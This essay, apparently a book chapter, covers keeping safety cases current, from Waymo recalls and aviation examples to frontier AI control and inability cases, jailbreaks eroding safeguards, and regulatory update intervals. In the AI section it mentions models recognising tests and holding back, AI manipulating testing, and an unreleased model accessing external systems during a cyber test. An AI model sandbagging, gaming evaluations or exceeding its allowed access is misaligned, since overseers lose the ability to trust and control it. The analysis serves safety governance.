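How much a manufacturer can usefully monitor also depends on how the rule is worded. Regulation 157 sets following distances, so software can count violations. It also forbids "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions, which somebody has to judge case by case. A third kind of rule requires the system to aim for stable motion in its lane to avoid confusing other road users. It gives no metric, so the manufacturer would have to choose a proxy, such as sudden swerves per 1,000 km.

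Monitoring can detect single events that crash statistics would not show. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop sign. Field monitoring identified the event, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a filing with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. The recall covered software released from August 20 until November 5, when a new version came out about six weeks after the event.

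### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The following spring, its cars entered closed construction zones 13 times, six around Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. In the recall report, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the company said the cars had either failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

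Waymo paused freeway rides, began updating its software on June 16 and gradually reopened the freeways from late July. But its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove on the shoulder.

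On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and kept its service on ordinary streets, which provides more than half a million rides a week. By the end of the month it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and the only remedy so far is to keep them off freeways. California's ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

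The DMV and Waymo in effect removed one part of the operational design domain and left the rest. That is proportionate if the argument for city streets doesn't depend on what failed. Lower speeds make mistakes less dangerous on city streets, but these streets have construction zones too, so a reviewer should ask whether the cars recognise those any better.

Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries in these incidents. It also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Even if both statements are true, a claim about closed lanes could still be false, because a rare situation has little effect on an average over all driving. The 270 million miles also end in June, before the autumn incidents and most of the driving with the updated software.

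The incident counts don't show whether the software update helped. There were 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 incidents in 40 days in the autumn, but without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody outside the company can compare the rates. The incidents were clustered, probably because cars with the same software make the same mistake at the same place. If the seven cars on May 18 reached the same closure one after another, a rule that closed the road to the fleet after the first entry could have stopped the other six.

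According to The Robot Report, California's 2026 rules require manufacturers to prepare a structured safety case. Press reports on the suspension don't describe what Waymo's case claims about closed lanes, how many entries into them it allows, or whether the October incidents crossed an internal threshold. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo's monitoring missed a breach, Waymo found one and carried on, or the case set no bound. A short public statement of the claim, the bound and the exposure would answer most of this without revealing much about the software.

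### Procedures as written and work as done

A procedure protects an assumption only if people follow it, and they often have good reasons not to. If the airport updates its visibility report every half hour, a pilot in changing fog may sensibly look out of the window instead, then copy the old figure into the log. The log would then show full compliance even though the pilot didn't use the procedure.

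Comparing two independent records can reveal workarounds like this. If the log and the aircraft's own clock show different times for the check, somebody probably filled in the log afterwards. An excess of readings just inside the limit is another sign. If the weather station recorded visibility of 550 to 600 metres about as often as 600 to 650, but the pilots' logs contain 5 readings in the lower range and 40 in the upper, some pilots are probably rounding up. Watching a random sample of operations and asking pilots what makes the procedure difficult can explain why they work around it. Pilots are more likely to answer honestly if their answers don't go to whoever handles discipline.

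For overridden alerts, the useful indicator is the share of correct alerts that people dismiss, because a high override rate isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the remote supervisors of a robotaxi fleet receive 1,000 alerts a month and override 900. An engineer checks a random 100 of the overrides against recordings and finds that 2 of the alerts were correct, which suggests about 18 wrongly dismissed alerts a month. Of the 100 alerts that the supervisors accepted, 22 were correct. The supervisors are therefore dismissing about 18 of 40 correct alerts, or 45%, although even perfect supervisors would have overridden about 960 of the 1,000. A reliable estimate needs a larger sample than this one, since 2 in 100 is consistent with anything from about 2 to 63 wrong dismissals a month.

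Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who doesn't understand what a system is doing may take over when it is behaving safely and make the situation worse. A reviewer should sample these overrides too.

People also check less as their trust grows. Hawkins and colleagues point out that monitoring is dull and people do it badly, especially when they rarely have to act, and that their skills fade without practice. Suppose an automated system fails once in 1,000 operations and its supervisor catches 95% of the failures, so that one operation in 20,000 goes wrong. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, but the supervisor, who now sees a failure only once in 10,000 operations, catches just half of them, so one operation in 20,000 still goes wrong. A case that multiplied the new failure rate by the old 5% miss rate would wrongly claim a tenfold improvement.

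The owner of the case can measure this decline in the same way as for code reviewers, by planting recorded failures in the supervisors' normal queue. The owner then tracks the share they catch over months and compares it with the value in the case. For drivers and pilots, simulator sessions are safer, but they probably overstate performance because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested. The owner should also measure how long people take to regain stable control after a handover.

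These measurements belong in the risk calculation. Suppose the camera loses the centreline on 3% of taxi operations within the limit and on 50% of those outside it. If pilots break the visibility rule on just one automatic taxi operation in 20, the overall rate is

0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 50% = 5.35%

which is above the 5% that A1 allows. The operator could make the check easier to follow, have the software refuse to start in fog, or tighten the limit, although a tighter limit may only increase the number of violations.

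## After a trigger: finding what is affected and repairing the case

If pilots break the visibility rule often enough to make assumption A1 false, someone has to work out which other statements in the case are now in doubt. Kelly and McDermid set out a method for this, and later researchers still use its terms. It has a damage phase (steps 1 to 3) and a recovery phase (steps 4 and 5):

1. Recognise that something challenges the case.
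2. Put a cross on the requirement, evidence or context that it challenges.
3. Trace which other elements it could affect.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Rebuild the damaged argument, from the highest affected claim down to the evidence.

A repair can damage something else, so engineers treat it as a new challenge and go back to step 2.

Step 3 follows fixed rules for how a challenge spreads through the assurance case. A challenge to a goal or a piece of evidence spreads up to the claims it supports, down to whatever supports it, and sideways to its context. A challenge to an assumption spreads to the goal that assumption is attached to and to everything beneath that goal. The rules are deliberately pessimistic and mark anything the change might affect. An engineer then decides which of the marked parts are actually affected.

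### One assumption, two branches

Suppose that the taxiing case has two more goals under G1, both resting on one more assumption (the details are invented, but the distances come from the braking calculation):

- Goal G3: "In normal taxiing, the aircraft stays within 5 metres of the centreline."
- Goal G4: "If it strays further, emergency braking stops it before it is more than 18 metres out, where its wheels would leave the runway."
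- Assumption A2: "When the camera can see the centreline, its position estimate is wrong by at most 2 metres."

The steering keeps the aircraft's apparent position within 3 metres, so with a 2-metre error its true position is within 5 metres. For G4, the 6.6-metre braking point, the 9.4 metres of sideways movement and the 2-metre error add up to exactly 18 metres.

A surveyor then checks the camera against precise satellite positions and finds errors of up to 3 metres at dusk. The engineers put a cross on A2 and trace the effects:

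| Element | Why the rules flag it | What the engineers find |
|---|---|---|
| G3, normal taxiing | Relies on A2 | False, because the aircraft may be 3 + 3 = 6 metres out |
| Steering logs | Support G3 | Still an accurate record of the apparent position |
| G4, emergency braking | Relies on A2 | False, because the aircraft may stop 6.6 + 3 + 9.4 = 19 metres out |
| Brake tests | Support G4 | Unaffected, because the testers measured distances without the camera |
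| G1, risk of leaving the runway | Depends on G3 and G4 | No longer supported |
| G2, dropping bad estimates | Also supports G1 | Unaffected, because its tests all used a hidden centreline |

The engineers can repair G3 by changing its 5 metres to 6. They don't need to change G1, because an aircraft 6 metres from the centreline is still 12 metres from the point where its wheels leave the runway. The damage to G4, however, affects the top claim.

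One repair is to start braking at 5.6 metres, but that is only 0.6 metres beyond the warning at 5 metres, so there would be more unnecessary stops. Another is to lower the speed limit from 25 to 23 knots. The aircraft then moves 8.1 metres sideways while stopping and ends up at most 17.7 metres out. But context C1 specifies 25 knots, so changing it flags everything under G1 again. Most of those elements will turn out to be unaffected. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason for each "no impact" decision, since a wrong one can hide the full consequences of a change.

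### Where the damage stops

Kelly and McDermid recommend two features that help an argument stay valid after a change, namely margins and separate lines of evidence for the same claim. They illustrate both with a nuclear reactor whose protection system must respond within 5 seconds. A software analysis gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. The engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim with plenty of margin, so the engineers could postpone repairing the argument. However, Kelly and McDermid think rerunning the analysis with a corrected tool is probably the best option.

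If the engineers postpone it, they should set a deadline. Tests cover only the paths through the software that they run, and the analysis had found a slower path than any test did.

In another of their examples, doubt about a component's failure rate undermines one claim after another until the claim that the whole system is safe fails. But the system's estimated failure probability is 1.3 in 10,000 and its limit is 1 in 1,000, so the estimate could rise more than sevenfold before exceeding the limit. The arrows in the diagram show which claims a change could affect, but engineers need the tolerance bounds, or a safety contract that stores them, to find out whether it does.

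### What must be on record beforehand

Engineers can trace only the links that someone has recorded. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the diagram leaves out links between pieces of evidence, such as a table of component failures that feeds a fault tree. Engineers can't rely on memory for these links in a large case. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the assurance case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

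Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, propose labelling each piece of evidence with its version, the inputs that went into it and their versions, the stage of development it came from, and the clause of the safety standard that requires it. Goals and context also carry the version of any design document they mention. The main part of the label for the braking calculation could be:

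- Evidence: braking calculation, version 2
- Inputs: camera error survey, version 1; brake test report, version 1; runway survey, version 3; operating limits, version 4

When version 2 of the camera survey arrives, a program can search the labels and flag the braking calculation as out of date, even if nobody remembers the connection. If the inputs have labels too, the program can follow a longer chain, such as from a component's life test to a table of failures to a fault tree.

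Jaradat and Graydon give the example of a fuel gauge for heavy vehicles, which can lose power to their steering and brakes if they run out of fuel. An engineer simplifies the gauge's software by moving one task into another. The labels show that an earlier check, which had found that the software could not get stuck in an endless loop, used the old design.

Software developers have long used the same idea to decide which files to rebuild. But the proposal is only two pages long, and Jaradat and Graydon had not implemented or tested it. Even a working version would only show that evidence is old, which doesn't make it wrong. Like change requests, the labels also would not detect gradual changes such as fading paint.

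### What the automated tools can do

Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 that automate at least part of this work. By their assessment, 17 can raise false alarms by flagging elements that a change doesn't affect, and only two estimate the size of an effect. Most industrial teams still did this work by hand. More recent work hasn't eliminated false alarms. One method relies on engineers to rule them out by inspection, according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025). People may stop paying attention to these alarms, as they may with triggers that go off too often.

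Some tools go further and renew the evidence. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) use a program that runs testing and verification tools and stores the results as claims. They wrote the argument for a self-parking car as logical rules, so the program can work out what each claim depends on. In their example, when the requirements change, the program reruns four goals, then reruns five others only if the first results have changed.

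This could save a lot of computing time, though Sorokin and colleagues call their experience preliminary and don't report how much it saved. They wrote the rules by hand and did not prove that individual claims were valid. In their sample code, the program records the testing claim once the simulation tool has run, without checking the results. The tool outputs a list of scenarios in which the car failed, so a team that copied this design could keep its case up to date and still have false claims in it.

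*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller process, using a robot that inspects a nuclear store as its example. After a change, engineers mark each affected goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain goals in an order based on the cost of renewal and how critical each goal is to safety. The paper doesn't give a formula for combining the two. It would be sensible to restrict the robot at once if a critical goal is in doubt, and to order the remaining goals by cost.

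They have built only the design-time part, which includes a plug-in that reruns a mathematical check of the robot's model whenever someone edits the list of required properties, then rewrites the matching part of the argument. A check like this is only as good as the property it tests. They describe one property as a guarantee that a radiation warning always puts the robot into its cautious mode. But the formula requires only that a warning and the cautious mode occur together at some point, so a robot that responded once and ignored every later warning would pass. (Another of their checks does cover the robot's speed after each reading.)

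*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) links claims directly to the engineering models they cite, so that software can trace a change in a model to the claims that depend on it. The paper demonstrates the method on the assurance case for an underwater vehicle. Like the other two projects, this one shows that the software can work on one example. None of the three compared engineers who used its tool with engineers who didn't.

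### Language models as reviewers

Yu and colleagues asked four language models to review four assurance cases, five times each. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness on a scale where lower is better. DeepSeek-R1 had the best average, 1.95, when given a worked example and step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o had the worst, 3.59, when given neither.

All four models sometimes reported problems that did not exist and missed some of the duplicated labels and unfinished goals. In the case for an infusion pump, two goals had the label G3. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both as unsupported, although one had evidence. An ordinary program could find duplicate labels more reliably and with less computation.

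The models were more useful for raising objections. DeepSeek-R1 produced the objection that the case for Baidu's self-driving software used the same operating logs to support two goals, and that the logs might not be enough for both. An engineer repairing a case needs to find shared dependencies like this, as the example of A2 shows.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the models' reviews. The four models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the scores probably understate what a team could get today. The experiment also tested general review rather than tracing a change. A team can test how well a current model traces changes by giving it an old version of the team's own case and a past change whose effects are known.

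Language models now write assurance cases as well as review them, and their work can be hard to tell from a person's, as *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out. The version label should therefore also record who or what wrote each element. Otherwise a team could unknowingly have the same model draft and approve a repair.

### Choosing a repair

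Kelly and McDermid ask whether engineers can weaken a requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence, and they also discuss changing the design. A team may have to withdraw a claim altogether as well. For the camera error, the choices are:

- **Fix the system.** A better camera would make A2 true again, but it would take months and need its own tests.
- **Restrict its use.** The 23-knot limit can start today.
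- **Gather evidence.** The surveyor's equipment may have been at fault, so a second survey is worthwhile, as long as the restriction stays in place until the results arrive.
- **Weaken the claim.** This works for G3, because nothing above it needs the 5-metre figure. If the engineers weakened G4 to allow an occasional late stop, they would have to add those excursions to the risk in G1.
- **Withdraw the claim.** Pilots taxi manually at dusk, or everywhere.

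The best response is often a combination. Here the operator could impose the speed limit immediately, repeat the survey, and order a new camera only if the survey confirms the error.

### Moving a threshold after an alarm

A team can also silence an alarm by changing its threshold, which is sometimes correct. The alarm for hidden centrelines goes off at 20 cases a month in a fleet that makes 400 automatic taxi operations a month. If the fleet grows to 800 operations, the normal rate of 3% produces 24 cases a month, and the alarm would go off in most months even though nothing was wrong.

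Now suppose that the fleet hasn't grown, the count reaches 22, and a manager who is tired of manual taxiing raises the threshold to 26. If the true rate has risen to the 5% that A1 allows, the alarm will take about nine months on average to go off, compared with two before. The manager should have decided how much bad luck to allow for before the count came in, though they may sincerely believe that 22 was bad luck.

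Raising the tolerance bound is more serious, because it changes what the case permits. If the owner raised the limit in A1 from 5% to 7%, the calculated risk of leaving the runway would rise by about 40%. That risk was already above the target in Denney and Pai's figures. A new bound therefore has to come from the same risk calculation as the old one. The owner should also compare it with the original bound, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.

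Abeywickrama and colleagues say that engineers should restore or adjust the thresholds of monitors once they have new evidence, but they don't say who should approve an adjustment. At a minimum, the record of a changed bound should let a stranger reconstruct the decision. For G3, it could be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Limit raised from 5 to 6 metres (original value: 5) |
| Prompted by | Camera error survey, version 2 |
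| Justification | 12 metres still remain, and G1 does not use the 5-metre figure |
| Other elements checked | G4 false and under separate repair; G2 and brake tests unaffected, with reasons |
| Where the old number appears | Monitoring software, operations manual, pilot training |
| Proposed by | Chief engineer |
| Approved by | A safety assessor who does not report to engineering or operations |
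| Expires | In six months, unless renewed |

The fifth entry is easy to forget. In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors to seek assurance that they can track each requirement in a case onto the plant. The guide also contains a precedent for the expiry date, since operators can justify a temporary modification outside the normal rules for a limited period.

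The same guide notes that international nuclear standards require independent verification of safety assessments. A full independent review takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's scheming case. Few organisations could repeat that every time a number changes. But an assessor with the completed record can check one bound much faster, and can ask for a wider review if the justification is inadequate.

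### Does maintaining a case make the system safer?

The Nimrod disaster is the best-known evidence that a neglected case can be dangerous. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later summarised its findings in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not raised concern and that people had come to accept them as normal.

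The Ministry of Defence outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages from the inquiry report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. When the manufacturers handed over the finished case in a PowerPoint session, about 40% of the risks in it had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

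The case was wrong from the start. It was completed in March 2005, about a year and a half before the fire, so it had little time to go out of date. Tracing later changes through it would not have revealed the hazard it had failed to address, but comparing it with the record of leaks might have. Auditors would probably have missed the hazard because audits of military safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave, looked at the process and not the substance.

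Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", shorten them, have them written in-house and give the people who operate and maintain the aircraft a major part in them. The ministry accepted 80 of the report's 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement issued that December. It is harder to find out how much safer the changes made military aircraft.

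One disaster can't show whether well-maintained cases prevent accidents, and Habli and colleagues found little other evidence. The main review of how well assurance cases work relied on published literature and interviews where people assessed their own practice. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Controlled trials are difficult because no company will pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues stress that the lack of evidence doesn't show that safety cases fail. They want researchers to compare safety cases with alternatives, such as detailed prescriptive standards, and to study how a case changes what engineers do.

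Safety cases may work partly by making engineers think hard about their system, and automated tools could remove that benefit along with the labour. It therefore seems safer to automate the search for outdated evidence than the decision about what a change means.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people with 6 to 25 years of experience. The interviewees ranked managing change as the second most important challenge, after the size of the cases, and said there was no effective mechanism for it. Seven recommended starting a case early and updating it often. The interviews are useful evidence about working conditions, but Cheng and colleagues had invited 45 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The study did not measure whether frequent updates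 led to fewer failures.

A cheaper experiment could fill part of the gap. Researchers could work out which claims in a case are affected by each of ten changes, then give several teams that case and those changes. Half of the teams would also have version labels and a tracing tool, while the other half would have only the documents. Comparing the share of affected claims each group found, and the hours it took, would show whether the methods help engineers repair a case correctly. The experiment wouldn't prove that repaired cases prevent accidents, but a method is unlikely to prevent accidents if it doesn't help with the repair.

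## Frontier AI models: cases that must be revised within months

The operator of a taxiing aircraft can lower the speed limit and then take months to repair the case, because the aircraft will hardly change meanwhile. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, rarely have that long. In their safety cases, they mostly make one of two arguments, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes for the risk of misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help anyone do serious harm. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer needs a control case, which is an argument that safeguards keep the risk low.

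### Why these cases age so fast

An inability test measures what a model can do with the tools, instructions and computing time testers gave it. Users may later give it more. A model that fails a hacking task when it has to answer at once may succeed when someone lets it run code and retry for a day.

The model can also change without the case owner knowing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many products run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Its case study is a government pilot in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced one of the two people who score each tender. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8% with GPT-4o, compared with 3.0% for two people. If OpenAI updated the model, the 2.8% would no longer be a measurement of the system in use.

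A control case becomes weaker over time because users learn how to get around the safeguards. Pumps and valves don't have this problem, because nobody is trying to make them fail. A small team looks for ways around a model's safeguards before release, but many more people look afterwards, and any of them can publish a jailbreak (an input that gets past the safeguards).

Finally, an inability claim covers only the models the developer tested. The next model is usually more capable, so the four-month allowance for successors in Google DeepMind's scheming case is risky.

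### Arguments that software can check

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes a partly automated remedy. According to the summary in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, its management system combines "Checkable Safety Arguments", which link claims to the current state of the AI system, with safety performance indicators like those in UL 4600. When the claims no longer match the AI system's state, the management system helps people revise the case. The paper demonstrates this on a template for cyber risk.

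An entry in such a system might look like this (the details are invented):

- Claim: the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack without expert help.
- Evidence: version 5 solved 3 of 40 hard hacking tasks, with a web browser and two hours of computing time per task.
- Automatic check: the released model has the same version, tools and time limit as the tested one.
- Indicator: tasks solved in a monthly rerun that uses the best publicly known prompting methods, with an alarm at 7.
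- Action: an engineer reviews the claim, and the model gets no new tools until the review is finished.

If a product team gives the model a code-running tool, the automatic check fails the same day, before anyone has misused the tool. The indicator detects better prompting more slowly. If the results of the 40 tasks are independent, it takes about two and a half months on average to detect a doubled success rate and gives a false alarm about once every three years.

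Software can't determine whether the 40 tasks resemble real attacks. A low score could also mean that the model recognised the test and held back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. So this claim needs a periodic expert check as well as an indicator.

### Linking safeguard tests to a risk limit

For a control case, a useful quantity to monitor is how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could connect this to a risk limit. The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. The developer tests it in four steps:

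1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. A red team, whose members play the attacker, tries to get the requests answered despite the safeguards. The developer records how long this takes, and adds time whenever a real user would have lost an account.
3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, and how their chance of success grows with the time they spend.
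4. The developer combines these figures and compares the added risk with the limit.

Averaged over how long attackers persist, the calculation comes down to

added risk = a × D × (s₁ − s₀)

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, s₁ is the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant, and s₀ is the chance with no assistant at all. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and the assistant raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.2%. That adds 0.04 successes a year. If the limit is 0.1, the developer may release the assistant. If the safeguards then collapse and the chance rises to 4%, the assistant adds 0.6 successes a year, six times the limit.

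The red team therefore keeps working after release and searches the internet and black markets for other people's jailbreaks. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they check it by simulating a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, which suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because attackers need time to finish their projects. A one-month response is therefore fast enough if the developer notices the jailbreak within two months. A developer that tested its safeguards only every six months would take three months on average to notice the jailbreak and one more month to respond, so the risk would typically be over the limit for a month. This supports their advice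 to test continuously, for example by paying outsiders who report jailbreaks.

The three-month figure also depends on the assumption that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. The method leaves no time to respond to harms that take only days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also warn that very cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

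A carmaker can check its leading indicators against later crashes, but successful large-scale attacks are hopefully too rare to allow this. An error in the experts' estimates could therefore go unnoticed for years. The method also works only if the developer can cut off access. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't take them back, so its case has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

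### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets dates and triggers for this kind of revision. Companies can voluntarily use it to comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which are separate from the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The experts who led the drafting say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

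A company that signs the Code writes two main documents. Its framework sets out how it assesses and limits risk in general, and a model report justifies the release of a particular model. The model report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which amounts to writing down some of the triggers in advance. Three measures govern the updates:

- Measure 1.2 requires quick evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies. It can define them by time, computing power used in training, stage of development, number of users or new tools, among other things.
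- Measure 1.3 requires an assessment of the framework every 12 months after release. The company must do it sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, "has been or will be materially undermined". Examples include a near miss and safeguards that are becoming much less effective.
- Measure 7.6 requires an updated model report when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. This could be because a listed condition has occurred, the model has new tools or more computing time, people use it differently, a similar model has had a serious incident, or new research casts doubt on the tests. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months.

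If the company changes a model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change, as with the taxiing aircraft's new camera. For anything the company discovers, the Code requires an update only within "a reasonable amount of time". By contrast, the company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A deadline for updating the argument would make sense too, even if it covered only a first decision on whether the model can stay in use.

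The word "materially" leaves a lot to the company's judgment, as does the offshore rule on material changes. A company can also skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. The first exemption has no condition about safeguards, so hundreds of new jailbreaks could appear for an unchanged model and the six-month update would not apply. The general duty to update would still apply, but only once someone had noticed the problem.

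The six-month rule also stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it. This saves work on systems that are probably less dangerous, but users have had the most time to find weaknesses in old models.

### Company frameworks and state laws

The table compares the Code with Anthropic's policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026. Google's yearly interval comes from a pledge in an earlier version of its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

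| Rules | Longest interval | What brings a review forward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | 6 months for reports on top models, 12 months for the framework | Grounds to think that the justification or framework is "materially undermined" | The company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Anthropic | 6 months for a report on the risks of its models | Release of a significantly more capable model, or significantly greater risks from an internal one | A published analysis; the chief executive and a designated officer decide on each six-monthly report |
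| Google | 12 months for the framework | New abilities that could undermine the earlier justification, or an alert threshold | A new assessment or a response plan |
| California | 12 months for the framework | A new or substantially modified model, or a critical safety incident | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic has the shortest cycle, with a report every three to six months. Each report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so the information may be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed. This trigger is valuable because companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them. However, Anthropic has no deadline for making that determination.

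Google's framework comes closest to separating an alarm threshold from a tolerance bound. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards, and sets alert thresholds below them. An alert threshold should flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. If a model reaches the alert threshold but Google judges it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it can be legitimate, but needs the same record and independent approval as any other change made after an alarm.

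Outside reviewers have noticed how much the framework leaves to Google. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* commends Google for letting post-release monitoring prompt changes to a safety case, but asks for more detail on what would make a change necessary.

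Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. About 16 months later, in August 2026, the company tightened its controls after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The pause was a strong interim action, but an earlier review might have prevented the incident.

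The American state laws mostly regulate documents and reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. An auditor could check whether a company acted on its own triggers, which few outsiders can do now.

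California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. This gives developers some reason to comply, but it also gives them a reason to write vague triggers, since precise ones are riskier for them. Regulators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring each framework to include at least a few numerical triggers.

Anthropic has also weakened a commitment. In its earlier policy, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 it has treated the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development if needed when it has clear evidence of a significant lead. The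 argument may be right about the industry, but the change means that a model can cross one of the policy's capability thresholds without Anthropic having to stop.

Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, Anthropic issued five versions of the policy, about one every five weeks. Frequent revision is better than leaving a known fault in place, but it means that the outside reviewer who checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures now has to establish which version applied to each decision.

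### Do the intervals keep up?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months they therefore grow by a factor of

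2^(t / 3.6)

| Months | Where the period comes from | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response time in the misuse case | 1.2 times |
| 4 | Successors covered by DeepMind's scheming case | 2.2 times |
| 6 | Model report updates under the EU Code | 3.2 times |
| 7 | Oldest information under Anthropic's schedule | 3.8 times |
| 12 | Framework assessments under the EU Code | 10 times |
| 24 | Update cycle for the Code suggested by its drafters | 100 times |

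The exact rate is uncertain. In METR's figures, time horizons also rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling every 4.2 months, although the latest tasks are new and harder. Even if doubling took seven months, time horizons would more than triple in a year.

Time horizons grow mostly because new models are released. A model already on sale improves more slowly, and a tenfold longer time horizon doesn't make a model ten times as dangerous. Under the EU Code, each new model needs a report before release unless an existing report can cover it. Six months between reviews therefore seems tolerable for a released model, as long as somebody tests its safeguards continuously. A year seems too long for the framework, because the company will apply the framework's risk levels, tests and alarm thresholds to models far more capable than those it knew when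 it wrote the framework.

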